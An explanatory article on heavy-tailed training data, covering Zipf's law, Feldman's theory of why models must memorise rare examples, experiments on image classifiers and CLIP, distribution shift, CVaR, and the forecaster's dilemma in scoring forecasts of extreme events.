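# Heavy tails in training data, and what a model loses when rare cases are smoothed out

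## What is the tail of a dataset, and when is it heavy?

The tail of a distribution is its low-probability part, which includes extreme values, rare categories and rare combinations. Almost every large dataset has one. An archive of chest X-rays may hold thousands of ordinary scans and two of some unusual disease, and a century of weather records holds mostly unremarkable days and a few hurricanes. Datasets differ a great deal in how much of their content is in the tail, and the tail is heavy when the rare cases together make up a sizeable share of the data.

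Training data are the examples used to set a machine-learning model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Statisticians treat these examples as a finite sample from a distribution that assigns a probability to every case that could occur. A rare event is a case with low probability under that distribution, and it may well be missing from the sample.

A predictive model takes an input and returns an output, such as a diagnosis for a scan. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train one, which is to look for the parameters that minimize the average loss over the N examples. The loss measures how far an output is from the correct one. Each example has a weight of 1/N in that average, so a disease that appears in a thousandth of the scans has a thousandth of the weight.

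A generative model learns the distribution well enough to draw new examples from it. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), a survey of generated data for extreme events, describes the main types. A generative adversarial network trains one network to produce imitations and another to detect them. A variational autoencoder compresses each example into a short code and learns to rebuild examples from such codes. A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step until an image or a recording is left. Large language models predict a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and generate text by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities.

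### Three kinds of tail

"Tail" can mean extreme magnitudes, rare categories, or rare facts, wordings or combinations. Evidence about one kind of tail does not necessarily apply to another.

Extreme magnitudes are unusually large or small values of something measurable, such as the pressure at the centre of a storm, the height of a flood, or one day's loss on a stock market. Because magnitudes lie on a line, a forecaster can fit a curve to the fairly large values on record and extend it, with some risk of error, to values that nobody has recorded yet.

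Diseases, bird species and languages are categories with no numerical order, so a model that has seen ten thousand cases of pneumonia may have learned very little about a rare lung disease that looks different on the scan.

Rare facts, wordings and combinations are harder to count. The birthplace of a minor composer may appear on only two web pages, and a phrase may be used in only one dialect. A combination can be rare even when each of its parts is common. If one street photograph in a thousand shows a horse, one in a thousand shows a flooded road, and the two are independent, then one in a million shows both. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, bases a theory of learning on this kind of variety. He models each class in a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, or groups of similar cases. Photographs of birds, for instance, divide by species, angle, and whether the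 bird is in close-up, in foliage or in the sky. The subpopulations relevant to a learning algorithm need not match any category a person would name.

The low-probability part of a dataset contains errors, such as mislabelled photographs and garbled sentences, as well as unusual but valid examples. Li and colleagues therefore separate rare classes, atypical but valid examples within a class, and noise, and they criticise earlier work for treating atypical and noisy examples as the same thing. Counting occurrences cannot distinguish valid examples from errors, since a correct example and a mistake may each occur exactly once.

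### Light tails and heavy tails

Human height has a light tail. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the tallest and shortest adult men on record as 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8. For American towns in the 2000 census, it compares New York, with 8 million people, to Duffield, Virginia, with 52, a ratio of more than 150,000. Average height describes most people fairly well. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in the same census, but this is a poor description of the places many people live, because a large part of the population lives in places hundreds of times bigger.

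A distribution is usually called heavy-tailed if its tail probabilities fall more slowly than those of an exponential distribution. In an exponential tail, each further step of a fixed size multiplies the chance of going beyond it by the same fraction, so the chance shrinks very fast. The normal distribution, or bell curve, falls off even faster, so its tail is light. The Student t distribution is also bell-shaped, but a parameter called its degrees of freedom controls the weight of its tails, and with three degrees of freedom they are heavy. The table compares the normal distribution with this t distribution, rescaled to have the same standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. It gives the chance that a value lands at least a given distance from the mean, in either direction.

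| Distance from the mean | Normal distribution | Student t, three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1 in 22 | 1 in 25 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 370 | 1 in 72 |
| 4 standard deviations | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 160 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 310 |
| 6 standard deviations | 1 in 507 million | 1 in 530 |

If someone measures a quantity once a day, a deviation of five standard deviations would occur about once every 4,800 years under the normal distribution and more than once a year under the t distribution. As the first row shows, both distributions put about 95% of their probability within two standard deviations of the mean, and the t distribution has slightly fewer cases outside that range. Someone who checked only that share could hardly tell which distribution had produced the data.

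### Power laws and Zipf's law

The best-known heavy tails follow a power law. A quantity x follows a power law if its probability density is proportional to x^(−α), where α is a constant called the exponent. The chance of exceeding x is then proportional to x^(−(α−1)). Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) write in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that the exponent is typically between 2 and 3, and that in practice the law usually holds only above some minimum value.

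If α = 2.5 and one case in 100 exceeds some value, about one in 280 exceeds twice that value and one in 800 exceeds four times it. If the tail were instead exponential, starting from zero, one in 10,000 would exceed twice the value and one in 100 million would exceed four times it.

Newman shows that such a law has infinite variance when α is 3 or less, and an infinite mean as well when α is 2 or less. The variance of any actual sample is finite, but it jumps whenever a new largest value arrives and doesn't converge as the sample grows. The largest value in a sample of n draws grows roughly as n^(1/(α−1)). At α = 2.5, a sample ten times as large has a maximum about 4.6 times as large, so the largest event in a historical record is a poor guide to the largest one still to come.

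Zipf's law is a form of the power law for things that can be ranked by how often they occur. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf made it famous in the 1930s, though the stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup had published the observation in 1916. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, and the tenth occurs a tenth as often. A word's rank is the number of words at least as frequent as it is, so if frequency is proportional to 1/rank, the number of words with a frequency of at least f is proportional to 1/f, which corresponds to α = 2.

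Suppose a world of a million items, be they words, facts or species, where the item of rank k has probability proportional to 1/k. To make the probabilities add up to one, divide each by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000, which comes to about 14.39. The first item alone then has a probability of about 7%. The shares of the rest follow from the same kind of sum:

| Items | Share of all items | Share of the probability |
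|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 52% |
| Ranks 1,001 to 100,000 | 9.9% | 32% |
| Ranks beyond 100,000 | 90% | 16% |

Each of the 900,000 items in the bottom row is very rare. The item at rank 100,000 has a chance of about 1 in 1.4 million per draw. Yet together the 900,000 items account for nearly one draw in six. If the probability instead halved with every step down the ranking, all the items beyond rank 20 would account for only about a millionth of draws, which is small enough to ignore.

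In a dataset of a million independent draws from this Zipf distribution, about 760,000 of those 900,000 items would never appear. The next draw would have a roughly 15% chance of being an item that isn't in the dataset. More data would lower that chance only slowly.

### Do real data look like this?

Word counts have a heavy tail that closely follows a power law. Clauset and colleagues counted 18,855 distinct words in *Moby-Dick*. The most common occurs 14,086 times, while about 84% of them occur six times or fewer. Counts above six follow a power law with an exponent of 1.95, close to the 2 that Zipf's law implies. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) likewise calls the simple form of Zipf's law a remarkably good approximation for many bodies of text.

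Language models read tokens instead of whole words, but token frequencies are also typically Zipf-like, according to *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025). A perfect power law is a straight line on a log-log plot of frequency against rank, but *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law* (2025) reports that many real datasets give several segments with different slopes. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* also points out that random strings of letters and spaces produce a power-law tail, so the curve alone can't establish whether rare items are worth learning. It shows only that much of a text consists of items that each occur rarely.

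For images, Feldman points to SUN, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled the objects. A few object classes have very many examples and most have few. The same pattern appears within the bus and person classes, where some combinations of visible and hidden parts are common and many others are rare. Datasets with more than 10,000 finely divided labels show the same imbalance. There is less evidence on variation within a class than on class sizes, because someone has to annotate the extra detail.

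Outside language, the evidence for an exact power law is weaker than its popularity suggests. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 datasets that earlier researchers had thought might follow one, including word frequencies, city populations, earthquakes and solar flares. They fitted a power law to each dataset, compared the fit with fits to artificial data drawn from a true power law, and then tried rival distributions. Seventeen of the datasets were consistent with a power law, but the evidence was truly convincing only for word frequencies. For most of the others, a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, was also plausible.

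This is less of a setback than it sounds, because a log-normal distribution is heavy-tailed too. The simple exponential failed in all but three of the comparisons. Real tails may still fall off faster eventually. For almost a dozen of the datasets, including earthquakes and solar flares, the best description was a power law with an exponential cut-off, which bends the curve downwards at the far end. The choice between these curves makes little difference when estimating how much of a dataset is rare, but it can make an enormous difference when predicting an event larger than any on record, because curves that agree within the range of the data may diverge beyond it.

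### Shift, synthetic data and filtering

How heavy a dataset's tail is can change, because the world changes and some people train on only part of the data they have recorded.

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases a model was trained on and the mix it is used on. A disease that appeared in one in a thousand training scans may appear in one in twenty scans during an outbreak. If the model misses every case of the disease, those misses would rise from 0.1% to 5% of all scans, even though the model hasn't changed.

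Synthetic data are training data generated by a model or simulator rather than recorded from the world. Developers use them where real examples are scarce, private or expensive, and Gu and colleagues survey attempts to generate rare events. Generated text and images also end up in later training sets unintentionally, and repeated rounds of this can degrade models, an effect researchers call model collapse.

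Filtering means removing items from a dataset by a rule or a score. A developer might drop web pages that contain words from a blocklist, or keep only those that a classifier rates as well written. Developers filter to remove noise, but the tail contains both noise and valid cases that are merely unusual.

Generating and filtering data can each change how many rare cases reach the next model, while barely changing the common words, the typical images and the averages. What does that model lose if it trains on fewer rare cases?

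## Why does a model need examples of cases it seldom meets?

Even without distribution shift, dropping rare examples from heavy-tailed training data can noticeably raise a model's average error. Each rare case has almost no effect on that average, but there are so many that their combined effect can be large. In the Zipf example of a million items, the 900,000 rarest made up nearly one draw in six.

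Feldman proved a lower bound on this loss in accuracy. In the simplest version of his mixture model, there are N subpopulations, each a single point with one label, and their frequencies have a long tail. A learning algorithm receives n labelled examples and must predict the label of the next draw. It has no information about which subpopulations are common or rare, and for many of them it can't work out the label without an example.

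Some of the examples will be singletons, meaning that their subpopulation appears exactly once in the dataset. A model misfits an example if it still gives that example the wrong label after training. For singletons, Feldman's result is:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of misfitted singletons

The multiplier τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has turned up exactly once. If a subpopulation has frequency α, the chance of drawing it exactly once in n tries is nα(1 − α)^(n−1). Averaging α with those chances as weights gives

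τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

where E is an average over subpopulations. A subpopulation's frequency is also the chance that the next case comes from it, so a model that has its label wrong adds that much to its expected error.

Feldman calculates the effect of misfitting singletons, the training examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation, for a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples. Each misfitted singleton adds about 0.47/n to the error, where n is the number of examples, or roughly one mistake in every 106,000 predictions. But about 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are singletons. A model that guesses their labels among ten equally common classes gets about 7,650 wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points of avoidable error. The best possible algorithm has an error of about 15% on the same problem.

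Almost all of the extra error from misfitting singletons comes from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n, where n is the size of the dataset. Much rarer ones appear once by luck and hardly ever come up again, so fitting their labels does little for accuracy. Feldman shows that if no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, misfitting singletons adds almost no error, even in a dataset full of them. A Zipf distribution has subpopulations across a wide range of frequencies, so many are near 1/n unless the dataset is much larger than the number of subpopulations.

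Real photographs never repeat exactly, so fitting one training photograph is useful only if it also changes the model's predictions on similar ones. Feldman calls this coupling, and the general version of his bound multiplies the added error from not fitting an example by the strength of the coupling. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example, has strong coupling when subpopulations form tight clusters. Feldman also proves coupling for some linear classifiers and argues that neural networks probably have it too, though that argument needs experimental evidence.

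### Why useful exceptions look like mistakes

It is hard to learn the useful singletons (examples that are the only one from their group) and ignore the rest, as an example from Feldman shows. A dataset consists of 10,000 draws from a world with 5,000 uncommon groups, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and 50 million freak groups, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. Each kind accounts for half of all draws. The dataset will contain about 1,800 singletons from uncommon groups and about 5,000 from freak groups.

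Learning a label from an uncommon group helps the model because another case like it comes along every 10,000 draws, while learning the label of a one-off outlier is almost useless. But all 6,800 examples appear exactly once, so an algorithm that has only the dataset can't tell the two kinds apart. If it ignores examples that appear once to avoid the outliers, it loses the uncommon groups as well. The best strategy is to fit all 6,800, even though most of that effort is wasted.

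Wrong labels complicate this only a little. If a photograph from a common subpopulation is mislabelled, the many correct examples outweigh it, and fitting the wrong label does harm. A singleton has no other examples from its subpopulation to outweigh its label, so a model should fit that label as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. Feldman scales the penalty for failing to fit such an example by the margin between the probability of the recorded label and that of the next most likely one. An algorithm with the lowest possible expected error will therefore store some wrong labels. In *SoK*, a review of research on memorisation, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) likewise conclude that mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups are statistically indistinguishable during training.

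This result concerns what an algorithm can infer from one dataset. More information can help separate valid rare examples from outliers; a person can look at the photograph, for instance. Li and colleagues describe tests by Carlini and colleagues that use several models. Separately trained models tend to disagree less on valid rare examples than on outliers, and small deliberate changes to the input reduce accuracy less on the valid examples. Li and colleagues think the distinction is worth making because privacy methods designed to stop a model memorising noise also discard unusual but valid examples, including ones that matter for fairness.

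Differential privacy is the best-known method of this kind. It limits how much any single training example can change the model, so the model can't memorise individual labels. Feldman cites results by Papernot and colleagues in which differential privacy lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. He also cites work showing that accuracy fell more for groups with fewer examples. Differentially private training also adds random noise, so failing to learn rare cases may not explain the whole drop.

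### Testing the theory on image classifiers

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They gave each training example a memorisation score, which is the chance that a model labels the example correctly when it is in the training set, minus the chance when it isn't. An ordinary photograph of a bobsled scores near zero, because the model can learn to label it from other photographs of bobsleds. A score near one means that the model gets the label right only if it has trained on that image.

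Computing this by removing one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and 4,000 on the smaller CIFAR-100. Each model trained on a random 70% of the data, so for any image they could compare the models trained with it to those trained without it. Usynin and colleagues recommend retraining methods like this one where there is enough computing power, because approximations that need less computing often give poor estimates of the true effect of removing an example in deep networks.

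About 32% of the ImageNet examples had scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by about 2.6.

Most of the 3.4-point drop comes from having a third less data. Only the remaining 0.8 points are evidence for the theory. That difference is small, and on ImageNet it is based on five training runs. It probably understates the value of valid rare examples, though, because the high-scoring images included mislabelled and unrecognisable ones, and removing those should do no harm or even help.

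If rare subpopulations matter in the way the theory describes, a model should get some test images right largely because of one training image. Feldman and Zhang also tested this prediction. They looked for pairs of images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and its presence raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. On ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an effect that large. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 pairs, covering 8.9% of its test set. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and thousands of examples per class, had 35.

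On CIFAR-100, they then deleted all the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. The deleted images had helped the models classify a few similar test images but had helped very little with the rest.

This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for the size of its effect. Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their effect on this test set, so a fresh test set would probably show a smaller drop. Some of the pairs are also artefacts of CIFAR-100, which contains many near-duplicates and photographs from the same series. Almost all the pairs with effects above 40 points were of these kinds. More than 80% of the pairs had smaller effects, and most of those showed similar-looking images from different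 sources. The models were all image classifiers, and the test images came from the same mix as the training images.

### What changes when the mix of cases changes

The case for keeping rare examples is much stronger if the mix of cases may change. Suppose a model has a 2% error on common cases, and a rare group makes up 0.1% of the data. The model's error on that group is 20% if the developer keeps the group's examples and 80% if the developer deletes them. If the error on common cases stays the same, deleting the examples raises overall error by only 0.06 percentage points, but that increase grows in proportion to the group's share of cases. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

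| | Rare examples kept | Rare examples deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Error on common cases | 2% | 2% |
| Error on the rare group | 20% | 80% |
| Average error, rare group 0.1% of cases | 2.02% | 2.08% |
| Average error, rare group 5% of cases | 2.9% | 5.9% |

Before the rare group grows, deleting its examples from the training data causes 6 extra mistakes in 10,000 cases, which few developers would notice. Once the group makes up 5% of cases, the same deletion causes 300 extra mistakes in 10,000.

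The general rule uses a density ratio. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in the training distribution, q(x) its probability in use, and ℓ(x) the model's loss on it, which here is its chance of being wrong. Then

error in use = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) w(x) ℓ(x), where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

The error in use is the average loss on the training distribution when each case is weighted by w(x), its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training. In the example, w is 50 for the rare group (5% divided by 0.1%) and about 0.95 for the common cases. A developer who knows these ratios can weight the training examples by them to estimate the error after the shift, or to train for the shift, without collecting new data.

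Reweighting works only if the dataset contains rare examples. A dataset of 100,000 cases would normally include about 100 from the rare group, and with a weight of 50 each they would count as 5,000. If they are removed, all the remaining examples come from common cases, so the reweighted error estimate is 2%, when the true figure is 5.9%. If only two or three rare examples remain, the estimate depends heavily on them, and a wrong label among them counts fifty times. If the training distribution gives a case zero probability, its weight is undefined because the ratio's denominator is zero.

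Nobody knows p and q exactly for images or text, so researchers often estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell examples of one distribution from examples of the other. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a case a probability c of coming from q, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) used a classifier based on density ratios to pick drawings and paintings out of a huge collection of web images. But such a classifier needs examples of a group to learn to recognise it, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing data.

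### The worst shift within a limit

Developers rarely know which shift is coming, but they can still ask how high the average loss could get if no case becomes more than, say, 50 times as likely as it was in training. If the limit is a factor of 1/a, the highest possible average loss equals the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level a, a standard measure of risk defined as the average loss over the worst fraction a of cases. For a factor of 50, a is 0.02, so the CVaR is the average loss over the worst 2% of cases.

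Suppose an adversary picks q to make the average loss as high as possible. The adversary has a total probability of 1 to assign and can give case x at most p(x)/a. The best plan is to give the highest-loss case its maximum, then the next highest, and so on until the probability runs out. That happens when the chosen cases have a combined training probability of a, because a × 1/a = 1. (The last case may get only part of its maximum.) No other plan does better, because moving probability from a lower-loss case to a higher-loss case that is still below its maximum raises the average. So the worst shift consists of the highest-loss fraction a of the training distribution, with every probability in it multiplied by 1/a, and its average loss is the CVaR.

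The same result follows from algebra. For any threshold t and any permitted q,

E_q[ℓ] ≤ t + E_q[max(ℓ − t, 0)] ≤ t + (1/a) E_p[max(ℓ − t, 0)]

where E_q and E_p are averages under q and p. The last step holds because q is never more than p/a. Both inequalities become equalities if t is the loss at which the worst fraction a begins and q is the adversary's choice.

In the example, the worst 2% of the training distribution contains the whole rare group (0.1%) and another 1.9% of common cases. The average loss over that 2% is (0.1 × 20% + 1.9 × 2%)/2 = 2.9% if the developer kept the rare examples, and (0.1 × 80% + 1.9 × 2%)/2 = 5.9% if not. These match the bottom row of the table, so if no case can become more than 50 times as common, no change in the distribution gives either model a higher average loss than the growth of the rare group to 5%.

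That calculation gives every case the average loss of its group. An adversary who could choose individual cases would choose only the mistakes. Both models are wrong on slightly more than 2% of cases, so each would have an error of 100%, which wouldn't distinguish them. CVaR is informative about shifts between groups only if it uses each group's average loss.

Like the density ratio, CVaR can't account for cases that have zero probability in training. Fifty times zero is zero, so these cases also have zero probability under every permitted shift. If a developer deletes the rare group and then computes CVaR from the remaining data, the result is 2%, and training the model to minimise CVaR won't restore the missing group.

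### Learning a rare group from related cases

The example assumes that deleting a group's examples raises the model's error on that group from 20% to 80%. That may be too pessimistic, because a model can learn about a group from similar cases. If similar cases held the group's error to 30%, the overall error after the shift would rise only from 2.9% to 3.4%. How much a model can learn this way varies and has to be measured by experiment.

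Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how leaving out a less common kind of image affects CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. They trained one CLIP model on 57 million images that were almost all photographs, and another on 57 million images drawn at random from the same web collection. Somewhere between 8% and 14% of the random sample were renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. The first model was right on 39.7% of test photographs, compared with 37.0% for the second. On renditions, the first was right on 17.8%, compared with 39.6% for the second.

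A developer who tested only on photographs would have chosen the model that was less than half as accurate on drawings. The gap was about as large in training sets of 4 million images as in sets of 57 million, so collecting more photographs didn't close it. But the more photographs a training set contained, the fewer renditions a model needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. A group that makes up 8% or more of the data is hardly rare, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of deleting a group than about how few examples of it would be enough.

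A model may need fewer examples of a rare combination than of the rare features that make it up. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the features present. They proved that such a model can learn the right weight for most features that appear only once, if the training labels contain no noise and most examples have at most one rare feature. It can then handle two rare features together without having seen the combination. With noisy labels and somewhat stricter conditions, the error grows roughly in proportion to the noise and the number of rare features combined.

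They tried the same idea on neural networks that had to add up the labels of three images. The training images were mostly handwritten digits, but ten characters from other alphabets each appeared exactly once, with a label from 0 to 9. Each test case put two of those ten images together. Networks that processed the three images separately and then combined the results had test losses of 0.14 to 0.18. A network that mixed the three images together from its first layer had a test loss of 23, even though it fitted its training data almost perfectly.

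When Zhou and colleagues added a strong penalty on large parameters, which discourages memorisation, the test losses of the networks that had done well rose to between 0.64 and 2.9, while their training losses barely changed. So these networks needed only one example of each part, but they had to memorise it. The test reused the same ten images in new combinations, which is easier than recognising new drawings of the same characters. The networks were also small, and the result depended heavily on a design that suited the task.

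Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, ran a similar test on more realistic images. They trained CLIP models on datasets that included different styles and object classes, then tested every model on sketches of the same set of classes.

| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
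| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes in the test's list of answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes outside that list | 36.9% |
| Photographs and other styles, plus sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on paintings, clip art and other styles closed a little over two-fifths of the accuracy gap between the photographs-only model and the one trained on the right sketches. Accuracy on quick doodles, another style tested, stayed poor however varied the rest of the data was. Some styles helped much more than others, and a few slightly lowered accuracy. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) similarly reports that no training collection made CLIP models more robust than the others did on every visual factor, such as shape or pattern. Varied training data therefore doesn't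 guarantee that a model will perform well on a particular group missing from it.

### When rare examples are present and don't help

The third row of the table shows that more coverage doesn't always help. Adding sketches of some classes made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches of others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, which was that a sketch must show one of the classes it had seen as sketches. They replaced those sketches with ones of objects that weren't possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. The new sketches came from a different collection, which may have contributed to the gain, but the result fits their explanation.

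*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows how memorising rare examples can let a model keep relying on a shortcut. Suppose most training photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand. A model can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. Exceptions, such as a cow on sand, should push it to learn the animals' features. But if each photograph also has incidental details that identify it, the model can memorise the exceptions one by one. Its training error then falls to zero, and training no longer pushes it to learn what a cow looks like.

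In a simplified mathematical version of this problem, Bayat and colleagues proved that a model trained in the standard way ends up relying entirely on the background for new cases. Without the identifying details, the model learns to use the animal. The effect is also large on real data such as CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where standard training had an average accuracy of 95.6% but only 47.2% on the worst group.

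This result is consistent with Feldman's theory because the two concern different kinds of rare example. The labels of Feldman's singletons can't be inferred from the rest of the data, so memorising them is the best a model can do. A cow on sand has the same shape as a cow on grass, and memorising it takes the place of learning to recognise cows by shape.

As a remedy, Bayat and colleagues put more weight on training examples that a model gets wrong when it hasn't trained on them. Accuracy on the worst CelebA group rose to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell to 92.4%. The method changes how much the model learns from exceptions, so the training data must still contain some.

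The most direct evidence against adding rare examples comes from *RobustCLEVR* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2023). They studied object-centric models, which try to divide a picture into its separate objects without learning from labels. For each of six methods, they trained one model on clean computer-generated scenes and another on a set where several kinds of corruption, such as blur, cloud or altered brightness, each affected 1% of the images. They scored the models on how well the objects they found overlapped with the real ones, where 1 is perfect. They concluded that including the corrupted images generally lowered robustness for every method except SPACE. In the table, each arrow goes from the score after training on clean images only to the score with corrupted images included.

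| Method | Clean test images | Blurred | Altered brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENESISv2 | 0.225 → 0.194 | 0.218 → 0.191 | 0.204 → 0.196 |
| GNM | 0.550 → 0.543 | 0.466 → 0.456 | 0.493 → 0.367 |
| IODINE | 0.647 → 0.288 | 0.627 → 0.274 | 0.275 → 0.290 |
| SPACE | 0.123 → 0.732 | 0.123 → 0.664 | 0.123 → 0.617 |
| SPAIR | 0.716 → 0.708 | 0.685 → 0.682 | 0.290 → 0.624 |
| eMORL | 0.411 → 0.197 | 0.397 → 0.192 | 0.204 → 0.219 |

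The scores on clean images make this hard to interpret as a finding about robustness. IODINE and eMORL lost about half their score on clean images as well as blurred ones, so they had become worse at the whole task. SPACE improved, but only because its clean-trained version scored 0.123 on everything, which looks like a failed training run. In the paper's other experiments, where Drenkow and Unberath kept the best of three runs, SPACE scored about 0.51 on clean images after training on clean data. With one model per method and training set, differences of this size could be partly luck. SPAIR is perhaps the fairest comparison because its clean score hardly changed. It improved greatly on altered brightness and stayed about the same on blur.

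Drenkow and Unberath suggest why the harm might be real for these methods. The models learn by reconstructing the images they see, so corrupted images may push them to reproduce the blur or cloud, which doesn't help them find objects. The dataset was also a fixed size, so every corrupted image replaced a clean one. Drenkow and Unberath add that their result contradicts earlier work on supervised models, where training on heavily altered images made models considerably more robust.

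## How can anyone tell that a model has lost the tail?

A developer can tell by scoring the model separately on rare cases, provided the test set has enough of them. An average over ordinary test data is unlikely to reveal the problem. In the earlier example, deleting a rare group raised the average error by 0.06 percentage points. On a random test set of 10,000 cases, a measured error rate of about 2% varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points, more than twice that rise.

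Tropical cyclones are a real example of the same problem, since they cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in a global climate simulation. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared two AI weather models, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, using a standard error score for probability forecasts. GenCast scored about 1% better over the whole globe and 3–5% better around cyclones. But it underestimated peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did at short and intermediate forecast ranges, and neither average showed this.

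### Scoring rare cases separately

The most direct measure is the error rate within each subpopulation. Someone has to label every test case with its group as well as its correct answer. The groups also have to be narrow, because a model with an 8% error rate on rare lung diseases overall could still have a 50% error rate on one disease that makes up a tenth of those cases.

Small groups can also produce false alarms. Suppose a model's true error is 20% on each of 100 groups, and the test set has 50 cases from each. The group that looks worst will typically have a measured error of around 35% by chance, so a developer should retest the model on new cases from that group before trying to fix anything.

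For rare events, recall is the share of real events that the model predicted, and precision is the share of its predictions that were correct. A model that predicts a flood every day has a recall of 100%, so recall means little without precision. Precision depends on how common the event is. If a model catches 90% of events and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary cases, its precision is about 8% when one case in 1,000 is an event and 83% when one in 20 is. Developers often plot precision against recall at different alarm thresholds to show the trade-off between them.

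CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction of cases, doesn't need group labels. But the worst cases aren't always rare, because a blurred photograph of a common animal or a mislabeled test case can also have a high loss. CVaR also relies on very little data, since the worst 1% of a 1,000-case test set is only ten cases.

*Diachronic Sample Integration* (Zhao, Wong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the CVaR of financial losses, usually called expected shortfall. The paper contrasts it with value at risk, the threshold where the worst cases begin. If the five worst losses in 100 cases are all 10, both measures are 10. If one of the five is 100 instead, value at risk is still 10, but expected shortfall, the average of the five, is 28. International banking rules have moved from value at risk towards expected shortfall for this reason, although expected shortfall is harder to estimate from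 limited data.

When the rare cases are extreme magnitudes, a developer can plot the model's error against how extreme each case was. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) plots error against the margin by which each event broke the previous record. Plotting the average signed error, or bias, shows whether the model predicts too little or too much. But even the best possible forecast can look bad on such a plot.

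### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains why with a simple simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, μ, with variance 1/3 and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3, both normally distributed with mean zero. The best forecast is therefore μ.

When the outcome is 3, μ averages only 1, and when the outcome is 6, μ averages 2, because luck usually accounts for much of an extreme outcome. The best forecast therefore underpredicts extreme outcomes by two-thirds on average, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome. A rising line on the plot isn't enough to show that a model has lost the tail, though it is stronger evidence if another model with the same information has a flatter line.

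Lerch and colleagues compared this forecast with one that always predicts zero, the long-run average, and one that always adds 2.5 to the best forecast. The table gives their mean squared errors.

| Forecast | All cases | Only outcomes above 1.64 (the top 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible (μ) | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Cries wolf (μ + 2.5) | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Scoring forecasts only on cases where a disaster happened rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. This is called the forecaster's dilemma. The forecast that always predicts disaster has ten times the error of the best one overall, but it scores better when only extreme outcomes count. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. If most of the variation in outcomes is predictable, the best forecast also scores best on the extreme cases.

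Keeping all outcomes but giving extreme ones more weight creates the same incentive. Suppose forecasters state a full probability distribution, the true density is g(y), and the evaluator multiplies each score by a weight w(y) that is larger for extreme outcomes. The forecast with the best expected score then has a density proportional to w(y)g(y), which exaggerates the chance of an extreme.

One remedy is to select cases by the forecast as well as by the outcome. In the simulation, the outcome averages 2 when the best forecast is 2, but −0.5 when the forecast that raises false alarms is 2, so the exaggeration is obvious. Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of check on cases where two weather models both forecast a record. The ranking stayed the same, though far fewer cases qualified.

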